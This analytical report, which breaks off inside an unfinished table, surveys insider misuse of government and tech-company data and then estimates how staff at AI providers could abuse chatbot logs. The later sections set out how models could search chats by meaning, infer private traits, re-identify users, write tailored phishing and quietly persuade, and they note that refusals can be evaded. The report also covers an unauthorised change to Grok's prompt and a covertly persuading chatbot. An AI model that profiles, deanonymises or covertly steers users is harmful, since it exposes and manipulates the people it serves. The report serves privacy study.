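In August 2026 Wired published internal US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) records obtained under freedom of information law. The records contain hundreds of allegations that employees and contractors misused law enforcement databases, according to Techdirt's *CBP Officers And Contractors Abused Government Databases To Stalk Their Exes* (2026). One officer allegedly used a government database to contact a flight attendant, and another allegedly took details from trusted-traveller applications to ask people out. An employee of CBP's parent department allegedly tracked several colleagues' phones using location data from advertising technology. Some staff allegedly passed information to suspected smugglers.

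The files run from 2009 to 2022, according to Engadget's *Surprise, surprise*. CBP has more than 60,000 employees, according to Mother Jones' *Customs and Border Agents Spied on Journalists*, so those 14 years cover roughly 840,000 person-years. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900 allegations, the rate is 0.2 to 1.1 per 1,000 person-years. Some allegations may be false, and the headcount excludes the contractors among the accused.

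The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, is much smaller than CBP but investigated its staff at least 414 times in about seven years, or about 59 times a year, according to the International Business Times. These investigations covered misuse of agency computers as well as data.

CBP also looked for journalists' sources, as ByteDance did. Mother Jones describes an inspector general's finding that one CBP unit used databases meant for tracking terrorists to investigate as many as 20 US-based journalists.

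### Twelve cases at the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. In September 2013, in reply to a question from Senator Charles Grassley, its inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse of those powers since January 2003 and two open investigations (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2013).

At least eight of the 12 cases involved a current or former partner. One employee found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and had the system record the calls, which captured her husband's voice. Another listened to the phone conversations of foreign women over about five years. A member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. One analyst instead queried a country's phone numbers to help him learn the language.

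Five of the cases came to light because the person admitted the misuse or took a polygraph test. One man disclosed his 2004 misuse in 2011, shortly before he was due to take a polygraph. Reviews of audit logs uncovered four cases, including the search for the former girlfriend's addresses, which reviewers noticed within four days. In another case, a woman told a colleague she suspected that the man she was sleeping with was listening to her calls, and the colleague reported him. Agency staff found the remaining two, but it is unclear how. Even if log reviews uncovered both, they found only half of the known cases, and a smaller share of all cases if other misuse went unnoticed.

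The inspector general's letter lists no dismissals, so counting only dismissals, as Facebook did to reach its 52, would give the NSA a total of zero. Seven of the 12 people resigned or retired before their agencies could discipline them, and the other five received penalties such as reprimands, loss of rank or loss of access.

The NSA's inspector general did not tell Grassley how many people could search the agency's systems. Twelve cases in 10.7 years would match Facebook's rate only if about 590 people had access, and the real number was almost certainly far larger. With 10,000 people, the rate would be 0.11 per 1,000 person-years. The NSA may have had less snooping because it vets its staff heavily, or it may have missed more cases.

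### Patient and social care records

Geoffrey Smith, who worked in children's services at Herefordshire Council in England, opened about 490 records and downloaded 94 documents about relatives and acquaintances over four days, including medical records and social workers' reports. He pleaded guilty under the Computer Misuse Act, and on 17 July 2026 a court gave him a two-month suspended sentence and 120 hours of unpaid work, according to SC Media's *Council worker sentenced for accessing sensitive family records* (2026).

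Smith opened more than 120 records a day, which a simple daily limit might have caught. But one prosecution isn't enough to estimate how common misuse is.

A conviction like his would be difficult to obtain in the United States. In 2021 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not cover people who misuse data they are allowed to open. The defendant was a Georgia police officer accused of taking a bribe to look up a licence plate.

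Hospitals can audit a whole log more easily than police forces can, because other records often explain why someone opened a file. Software can remove every lookup that an appointment, admission or prescription explains, leaving far fewer for people to review. Some of the remaining lookups may still be legitimate, since a doctor may have advised a colleague by phone without leaving a record. Monitoring at one US medical centre caught enough staff snooping for researchers to test whether warning emails stopped them from doing it again.

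Matching support workers' lookups to case numbers, as Google's engineers recommend, works the same way. Engineers' lookups would be much harder to match, because an engineer may open an account to investigate a fault that no user has reported.

### How well the comparison holds

Curiosity is the motive that most clearly carries over to tech companies. Partners and former partners were the targets in most of the known NSA cases, and they appear throughout the police, Facebook and MySpace cases. Some police and NSA staff snooped despite rules, warnings and often training, so there is little reason to expect tech staff with similar access to be immune.

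Police misuse of records can be a guide to misuse at a company with users around the world, even though police work among the people they look up. A service with a billion users will include most of its own employees' friends and former partners, so its employees may also be tempted to look up people they know.

A bigger difference is that police must answer to the public. Deb Roschen, a former county commissioner in Minnesota, used an open-records request to find out that officials had searched for her, her husband and her daughter. Facebook users had no similar way to check. Victims should therefore discover more misuse by police than by tech workers, which suggests that tech companies would miss more.

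Police officers look up named people all day, so a personal search is easy to hide among the rest. Most engineers rarely need to open a particular person's account, so a company that checks for such lookups should notice them more easily. Support workers are more like police officers in this respect.

Driver databases mostly hold addresses, photos and vehicle details, while a tech company may hold years of private messages, which give a jealous employee more reason to look up a former partner.

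### Rates and detection rates

| Body | Period | Known cases | People | Per 1,000 person-years | How cases came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota police, confirmed misuse | Fiscal 2012 | 88 people | 11,000 users | 8 | Agency investigations |
| Minnesota police, questionable searches | Fiscal 2012 | Over 5,500 people | 11,000 users | Over 500, mostly unproven | Auditors' review of logs |
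| California police | 2024 | 74 violations | 119,400 employees | 0.6 | Agency investigations |
| US police, Associated Press count | 2013 to 2015 | At least 665 penalties | Unknown | Unknown | Audits, complaints, other inquiries |
| CBP | 2009 to 2022 | Hundreds of allegations | Over 60,000 employees | About 0.2 to 1.1 | Unclear |
| NSA | January 2003 to September 2013 | 12 people | Unknown | Unknown | 5 admissions or polygraphs, 4 log reviews, 3 other |
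| Herefordshire Council | Four days | 1 person | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |

The Minnesota figures give the widest range of detection rates. The 88 known cases would be 1.6% of the total if all of the roughly 5,500 flagged users had misused the website, and 16% if one in ten had. Both percentages assume that the 88 were among the flagged users.

California's figures allow a rougher check. If its law enforcement employees had misused data at Minnesota's confirmed rate of 8 per 1,000, there would have been about 955 cases in 2024, and the 74 reported violations would be about 8% of them. If only half of those employees used CLETS, the state's law enforcement database, the share would be about 15%. It would also be higher if California officers misused data less in 2024 than Minnesota officers did in 2012, which is possible. At the NSA, log reviews found at most half of the known cases.

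The lowest estimates probably include many officers who only looked up themselves, which is misuse but not the kind that users of a tech service fear. For lookups that a victim would object to, a detection rate between 10% and 50% seems more plausible, though the 10% is a judgement. That range also covers most of the 9% to 21% implied by Stamos's guess about Facebook. Applied to Facebook's 1.9 dismissals per 1,000 person-years, it would mean that about 4 to 19 of every 1,000 people with access misused it each year.

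## What can staff at AI providers see, and what have they done so far?

Some staff at AI providers can open an identifiable user's chats, for example to investigate abuse, much as Facebook's engineers could open a profile. But the largest known group of people who read chats at these companies, the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, don't see usernames and apparently can't choose whose chats they get.

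### What the companies store

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, collects the prompts people type and the files, images, audio and video they upload, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). It also collects IP addresses, each device's rough location and, if the user agrees, its exact location. People who connect their phone contacts send OpenAI their address books, which include people who have never used ChatGPT.

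ChatGPT also stores memories of each user, which users can delete separately from their chats. An insider may find a memory summary more useful than the chats, because a few lines could reveal that someone is pregnant or looking for a new job.

Agents, which carry out tasks for the user, add other people's words to the stored data. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can use email and other accounts the user connects, and OpenAI counts data from connected services as user content. If an agent reads a doctor's email to book an appointment, that email can end up in the stored data even though the doctor never agreed to OpenAI's terms. The agent doesn't necessarily copy the whole mailbox.

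In a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed health topics with ChatGPT, and more than a third their finances. Respondents also doubted that their conversations would stay private, which means many people seem to confide in chatbots despite their doubts.

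### Who may open a chat

OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers open consumer chats for four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping users or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models. It says it limits access to people who need it, trains them first, and logs and monitors every time they open user content. It calls the number of people with access "limited" but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate of misuse per person.

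The first three reasons are much like those Google Cloud gives for opening its business customers' data. Improving models is different because it requires people to read a steady supply of chats in which nothing has gone wrong. Users can opt out of it, but opting out does not affect the other three.

The companies revise their rules often. The table shows OpenAI's rules as of early December 2026. For the other companies, it shows rules published in 2025, which may have changed since.

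| Provider | How long it keeps ordinary chats | What it may keep longer | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats it has separated from the account, and data it needs for security or legal reasons | Authorised staff and service providers, for the four reasons above |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training; up to two years if the chat broke its rules | Safety staff enforcing its rules; others with the user's consent |
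| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default, which users can change | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years | Human reviewers, including those at outside firms |
| Meta (Meta AI) | No fixed period | No fixed period | Meta may review chats using software or people |
| xAI (Grok) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Data it needs for security or legal reasons | A limited number of authorised staff |

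Deleting a chat protects it from insiders who look for it later, but not in every case. Google keeps chats that reviewers have seen even if the user then deletes them, although it first disconnects them from the user's account. A court order in OpenAI's lawsuit with the New York Times required the company to keep deleted chats for part of 2025, and OpenAI restricted access to a small, audited legal and security team.

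Even after a user opts out of training, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' content unless they choose to share it.

### Project Lily

OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations. They check whether a reply answers the question and whether it flatters the user, talks down to them or sounds as if the chatbot were human. People are well placed to notice these problems, and OpenAI has good reason to fix them, since lawsuits blame an overly flattering version of ChatGPT for several suicides.

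The reviewers don't see usernames, but according to Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a summary of the user's memories sometimes appears above the prompt, showing what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. The summary can also include hobbies and personal background, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

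Before the chats reach reviewers, OpenAI runs them through Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details. OpenAI designed it to detect eight kinds: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI has released one version to the public and uses a specially trained version itself.

On a standard test, after OpenAI corrected errors in the test's labels, the public version found about 98% of the personal details. That still leaves a fair number of leaks. Suppose a conversation contains five personal details and the filter has a 2% chance of missing each one, independently of the others:

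1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

About one such conversation in ten would reach a reviewer with at least one detail showing. The figure could be lower, because OpenAI's own version may work better on chats. It could also be higher, because OpenAI warns that the model can miss unusual identifiers and make mistakes in short texts, where it has little context. On one specialised kind of text, the model scored 54% on a measure that combines missed details with false alarms, and a small amount of extra training raised the score to 96%.

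Perfect masking wouldn't make every chat anonymous either. Anyone who knows a small island can identify a user who mentions being its only vet, even if the user gives no name, address or phone number. In 2019, a reviewer passed more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT. The recordings carried no account names, but reporters tracked down some of the people in them from what they had said.

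### What a reviewer could do with a chat

A Lily reviewer would find it hard to use the job to stalk someone. The Facebook engineers who were caught searched for women they already knew, whereas a reviewer would come across an acquaintance only by chance. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT, so a reviewer who read 10,000 conversations a year would be very unlikely to see one from a particular former partner.

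The same limit makes reviewers less useful to a government looking for a critic. A thief might find more to use, such as a password the filter missed, but would have to wait for one to turn up. Tech Times UK also reported that reviewers earn more than $50 an hour. At 160 hours a month, six months' pay is about $48,000. A reviewer who had a 10% chance of being caught and would need six months to find a similar job would therefore expect to lose about $4,800 by taking a bribe, 16 times as much as the hypothetical support worker who earned $500 a month.

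The more likely misuse is sharing users' conversations with colleagues. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon workers who listened to Alexa recordings sometimes posted amusing ones in internal chat rooms. In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla workers who labelled video to train its driving software had shared customers' recordings with each other, including one of a naked man. In both cases the workers had permission to see the material and could share it without knowing whose it was. Someone who shares an odd conversation with colleagues may not think of it as snooping.

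### What OpenAI told its users

A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page, according to Constantin.

OpenAI tells users about human access on its consumer data page, where it also advises them not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. But in August 2026, its page on how it uses data to improve its models described training and the opt-out without mentioning human readers. A user could have read that page carefully and accepted that software would learn from their chats, without learning that a contractor might read them.

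Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, apparently on 16 September 2026, two days after Cox's article. They allege that the company misled people about privacy and let "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The volume is plausible, since 300 reviewers each reading 40 conversations a day would reach 1.2 million in 100 working days. It is harder to say whether the help pages and the opt-out amount to consent.

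Constantin argues that European law puts the duty to inform users on OpenAI, whether or not a contractor could identify them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must tell people about such transfers when it collects their data. The duty depends on what the organisation itself knows about them, so hiding usernames would not remove it. OpenAI could reply that its privacy policy already mentions service providers who process personal data, but the ruling probably doesn't settle whether such a general mention is enough.

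### Reviewers at other AI companies

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. It says it does this only for users who have opted in, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Project Lily is therefore unusual mainly because the public knows more about it.

Contractors reviewing conversations with Meta's AI have seen users' personal information. According to Fortune (2025), Meta replied that it deliberately limits what contractors see but permits access to some personal information on projects to personalise its AI. That is a reasonable explanation, since it's hard to judge whether an answer suits someone without knowing anything about them. But this access also means that reviewers working on personalisation can identify users most easily.

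At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, workers on Project Rabbit transcribed real users' spoken conversations with its chatbot, Grok. Business Insider reported in 2025 that the project was meant to improve Grok's voice features, but that many of the recordings were sexually explicit. One former worker said the work felt like eavesdropping. Recordings are also harder to anonymise than text, because a friend or colleague could recognise the speaker's voice even with names masked.

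These authorised reviewers add to the number of people with access, but a base rate should separate them from staff who can search for an account by name.

### Reading chats to prevent violence

Safety staff have the more powerful kind of access. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had discussed a user's violent chats months before the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some wanted the company to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police until after the shooting. It said the chats had not shown a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

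The employees were doing their job, and most people would want someone at OpenAI to read messages like these. But the case also shows that one person's chats can circulate widely inside a company for a good reason. This safety work is separate from Project Lily, and unlike Lily's reviewers, these employees were dealing with an account that OpenAI could ban and potentially report to the police by name.

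OpenAI later said that under its revised rules it would have reported the account. Public pressure after such a case pushes companies to read more chats, involve more staff and act on weaker signs of danger. That may save lives, but it also gives more people access to the most disturbing and private things users write. A company that added safety reviewers without improving its checks on them would repeat Facebook's mistake of letting access grow with the workforce.

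A dishonest safety reviewer would also be difficult to catch. Flagged chats are expected to be alarming, so a reviewer who spends a long time on one has an obvious excuse, and a search made for personal reasons would be as easy to hide as it is in police work.

### Misconduct inside AI companies

The known misconduct and security lapses at AI companies have mostly involved company secrets and systems rather than users' chats. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. The company promised to publish the prompts and to monitor Grok around the clock.

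There is no sign that whoever changed the prompt read anyone's conversations, so the incident doesn't count as snooping. It is still relevant to how well xAI controlled its staff at the time, because one person was apparently able to bypass the company's review process for a change that would affect every user of the bot on X.

OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, Wired reported in February 2026. The case resembles the one against Michele Spagnuolo at Google, who allegedly profited from aggregate data on what users had searched for. But the OpenAI employee reportedly used information about the company, and nothing public suggests that it came from users' chats.

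An OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October 2026, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The device was allegedly meant to record executives' conversations, so the case wouldn't count as misuse of user data even if the engineer were convicted.

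Meta's lapse is the closest of these to a failure to protect personal data, but the people affected were its own employees. Meta had been tracking how staff worked on their computers in order to train AI, and in June 2026 it emerged that the company had left the data open to others inside Meta. If the tracking captured employees' screens while they were handling users' accounts, the data could have included some user content. The exposure also doesn't show that anyone misused the data.

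### No known case of snooping on a chatbot user

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of someone at an AI provider looking up a particular person's chatbot conversations for personal reasons, as David Barksdale did with Google users' accounts. The former Meta engineer accused of downloading 30,000 private images allegedly took them from Facebook users, not from chats with Meta's AI.

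The closest case to an exception is the leak that exposed Project Lily. 404 Media saw real users' prompts as well as internal documents, so someone with access presumably showed them to a reporter. Under a strict reading of this report's definition, that is misuse, because rating answers doesn't require showing them to the press. But the public learned about the project through the leak, and the motive was very different from that of an engineer looking up a woman he had met on a dating app. Still, if one worker could pass prompts to a reporter, another could have passed them to someone else.

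The lack of known cases is weak evidence that snooping is rare. Facebook's count of 52 dismissals became public almost six years after the period it covered. If a similar count existed for the first 20 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and took as long to come out, it would become public in 2030.

Victims are also unlikely to notice unless the snooper gives himself away, as Barksdale did. If someone reads a former partner's chats with a therapist-like chatbot and says nothing, the victim sees no sign of it. Even a victim who suspected something might blame a shared laptop or a guessed password before an OpenAI employee.

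The companies should know more. OpenAI says it logs all access to user content, so it could compare the accounts its staff opened with the reasons they gave. It could also check whether staff knew any of the account holders, as MySpace's managers did using friends lists. No AI provider seems to have published the results of such a check, or how many people it has disciplined for opening chats without a good reason.

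## What does a generative model add to an insider's reach?

None of the insiders in the earlier cases needed a generative model. David Barksdale read the teenagers' messages himself, and Ahmad Abouammo typed usernames into a search box at Twitter. Some staff at AI providers can open a named user's chats in much the same way, and a model would save them little more than reading time.

A model helps an insider more when they have no name to start from. The Saudi adviser who paid Abouammo had to tell him which accounts to look up. With a model and a large store of conversations, an insider could ask for every user who criticises a government and get a list of people the buyer had never heard of. Companies could already search many accounts for keywords, but that finds only the words the searcher thought of. A search for "pregnant" would miss a woman who asks which cheeses to avoid and when morning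 sickness ends, but a model would probably infer from those questions that she is pregnant.

### Searching by meaning

Anthropic already runs searches like this for legitimate purposes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system the company uses to study what people do with its chatbot, Claude. Claude writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude gives each group a title and description. An analyst sees the groups but not the conversations. In a sample of a million chats, more than 10% were about building websites and mobile apps.

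To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio sorted 94% of them into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations change topic more often than artificial ones, so Clio may be less accurate on them.

Clio also discards any group that covers too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example minimum. Claude then checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final groups.

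These protections are optional, however. When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, they leave out the minimum group size and the final check, and they can trace the results to individual accounts. They have good reason to do so, since Clio helped them find a network of automated accounts that used Claude to mass-produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Before the 2024 US elections, staff had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on those.

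Anthropic says that only a small number of authorised staff can see these results and that it doesn't ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone. Nothing suggests that anyone has misused the system. But a dishonest employee who controlled a similar system could use it to produce a list of accounts instead of anonymous totals.

Finding a few unusual people is harder than sorting common topics. Suppose 100 of a million users are anonymous critics of a government, and a model classifies each user correctly 99% of the time. It would flag 99 of the critics, but also about 10,000 of the other 999,900 users. The insider would still have to check everyone flagged, though that is much easier than checking a million people. If a government acted on the list without checking it, it could arrest people who had never criticised it.

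### What it costs to read everyone

Suppose a provider has a million users and stores 20,000 tokens for each. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so the provider stores about 15,000 words per user.

1,000,000 users × 20,000 tokens = 20 billion tokens

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it cost $48.81 to run Clio on 100,000 conversations. If each user's text consists of ten conversations of 2,000 tokens, there are 10 million conversations:

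10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $48.81 = $4,881

That is about $0.24 per million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need an hour per user, or a million hours in total, about 500 years of full-time work. At $15 an hour, the reading would cost $15 million, roughly 3,000 times as much as the model.

The price dates from 2024, and a more capable model could cost several times more. The estimate of 20,000 tokens may also be too low. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT users react to what a model infers about them, notes that heavy users can accumulate thousands of conversations. But even if both the price and the amount of text were ten times higher, the model would cost about $490,000 and the human readers $150 million.

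A generative model saves an insider money, but reducing the need for other people probably matters more. An insider who wanted to read everyone's messages once needed hundreds of accomplices, any of whom might have told someone. A model could do the reading instead, so a single employee could attempt it without that risk.

### Inferring what people never said

A model can also work out things that users never stated. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours labelling eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched the labels 85.5% of the time on its first guess, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labelling. In one illustrative example, GPT-4 places a commuter in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre the city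 is known for.

After a commercial tool had masked the obvious clues (places, names, ages and dates), GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

The labels were the researchers' own judgements, and the test used only those they felt fairly sure of. The test therefore mostly shows that a model can make the same inferences as a careful reader, but faster. GPT-4 did go a little further on 51 labels that the researchers had needed the names of the Reddit forums to work out, getting many of them right without seeing the names.

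*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports a similar test on chatbot histories. The researchers collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people described themselves, and had a model guess personal traits from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The paper is inconsistent about whether place names stayed in the text, and if they did, country would have been fairly easy to guess.

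The model's errors were systematic. It misidentified half of the women as men, apparently because it associated technical questions with men, and it placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An insider who relied on this model to find older women would miss most of them, although a newer model might do better.

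Staff who can already see a user's name and rough location would rarely gain much from inferring country or gender, so inferences about health, money and politics matter more. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation. Zaman and Garimella also compared ChatGPT histories with Google search and YouTube records for 212 of their Indian participants. Education and voting preference were easier to infer from the chats, while religion and income were easier to infer from the searches.

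An insider often wouldn't need to infer personal information. Users had volunteered it in about a third of the 1.24 million messages that Zaman and Garimella collected.

### Putting names back

Re-identification means working out who wrote a text after someone has removed the name. Staff who look up accounts by name don't need it, so it matters mainly for people such as the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing usernames.

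*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, the researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, removed names and links, and had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent correctly identified 226 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no name, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In the second, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. With the system set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found the right account for 45% of the profiles, while an older method did so for 0.1%.

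People who link their accounts to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, so these rates are probably too high for users who are. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) has the same limitation, because it used 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their lives. The best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. After names were masked in a sample of the interviews that models had identified, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them.

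Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews about how people used AI at work, which Anthropic had published without names. They could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate seems the better guide to ordinary users. If it held for ChatGPT conversations, a reviewer who read 10,000 a year would see about 340 whose writers a model could identify. The number is probably lower, because an interview about someone's job reveals more about them than an everyday request, such as one for a recipe.

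At $1 to $4 each, naming a million people would cost $1 million to $4 million, compared with about $5,000 for reading their chats.

### Writing to someone, or as someone

Scammers like those who bribed Coinbase's support workers could do much more with a chat history than with a customer record. A chat history might contain the name of the customer's manager or a bill the customer is worried about, and a scammer could use a model to write each person a message based on those details.

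Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested how much such details help. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write fake scam emails for each of them. The simplest emails mentioned only the person's workplace. The most detailed also used their name, job title, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. Each of the three steps up in detail made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale. The odds that someone said they would click the link rose by 28% per step, so they roughly doubled from the simplest emails to the most detailed (1.28³ ≈ 2.1).

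The participants knew the emails were fake, so these figures don't show how many people would click in a real inbox. Their explanations may be more useful. They found an email credible when it got details about their work right, and suspicious when the details were wrong or vague. An insider could take those details from what the person had written, while an outsider has to guess them or collect them from public pages. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which used public social media posts, people also found the more personalised emails less suspicious.

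Impersonating someone in writing is harder to test. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages. Twenty of the researcher's friends and colleagues each chatted with two hidden partners and had to say which was the researcher. When the partners were the researcher and the system, 13 of the 20 chose correctly. In 10 further rounds, the partners were the system and a friend imitating the researcher, and the judges picked the system 7 times.

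Neither result differs reliably from a coin toss. With only 20 rounds, the true rate of correct choices could be from about 43% to 82%, so the system may have been nearly perfect or fairly easy to spot. The study also covers only one person. A chatbot provider's data would suit the task less well than private messages, because people don't write to a chatbot the way they write to a sister. Agents that read users' email would give providers data closer to private messages.

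Impersonation doesn't require AI. In 2012 Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, and emailed her family and friends as her for almost three years, copying her habit of using semicolons. Linguists later noticed that he used them differently than she had. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), which recounts the case, reports in its title that authorship verification still catches AI imitations. These checks help investigators more than victims, since few people run them on a message from a friend.

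### Persuading users

Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the debaters moved people by about 8 points and AI moved them by about 14. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

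In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was too little to distinguish from zero, although a small effect was detectable on a broader measure. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

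The studies found similar effects once a persuasive conversation started. The open conversation in Velez and colleagues' study moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 14 that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The covert chatbot rarely had such a conversation. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of its chats, and 40% of its users never saw the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. People who received more covert arguments were no more persuaded than those who received fewer.

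An insider who secretly changed a chatbot's instructions would face the same difficulty. Blatant changes attract attention, as the unauthorised change to Grok did, and subtle ones have little effect. Users rated even the restrained version as more biased than the unmodified chatbot and were less willing to recommend it. If the effect is real, one percentage point among a million people is still 10,000 people, which could matter in a close election.

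Stored user data also adds less to persuasion than to scams. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to how much information it gave, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Anyone with a capable model can produce claims at the higher rate without stored user data.

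An insider could add a list of the right people to approach, but few users raise politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. People who do raise politics also tend to be harder to persuade. The AI's persuasive effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, it had fallen from about 13 points to 2.

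### What would slow an insider down

A search of everyone's chats leaves a much larger trace than a single lookup, and it can't pass for ordinary support work as a lookup can. The trace helps only if someone examines it. Ali Alzabarah allegedly opened the data of more than 6,000 Twitter users, and months passed before the company questioned him. AI providers also run large jobs on user content for training and safety, so a job's size wouldn't be enough to show that it was improper, and someone would have to check what it searched for.

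Providers meter computing because they sell it, so a large search should leave a record of who ran the model and how much text it processed. That record is more useful than the cost for detecting misuse, because running Clio over 100,000 conversations cost less than $50, too little to stand out in an AI company's budget.

A model might also refuse. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that refusal rates ranged from zero to about 11%, depending on which company made the model. Many of the refusals at the top of that range seem to have been reactions to distressing subjects in the comments, not to the profiling attempt. Lermen and colleagues think better safeguards might help but are pessimistic, because most of the work looks like ordinary summarising and searching.

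Wen and Li cut correct identifications from 75% to 22% by adding privacy instructions. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had found it during its search, so the name could remain in the system's records. Refusals may be least dependable inside an AI company, where some staff can presumably run models without the public product's safeguards.

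## Which access controls have reduced misuse?

Companies already use most of the controls that might stop an insider from running a model over everyone's chats, such as narrow permissions and access logs, to prevent ordinary snooping. Few have published how misuse changed after they introduced one of these controls. The fullest public history is of Ring, the home camera company, because the FTC reconstructed it when suing the company in 2023.

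### Ring's three rounds of restrictions

Before September 2017, every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open every customer's videos, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023). The videos included footage from indoor cameras in bedrooms, bathrooms and nurseries. Until July 2017, nothing stopped staff from downloading the videos and sharing them. Ring's handbook banned misuse, but the company gave no privacy or security training until May 2018.

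Between June and August 2017, a Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom". A colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not escalate the complaint until noticing that the man watched only "pretty girls". Ring then checked part of his activity and fired him.

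Over the next year and a half Ring narrowed access three times.

| Period | Who could open customers' videos | Incidents that became known |
|---|---|---|
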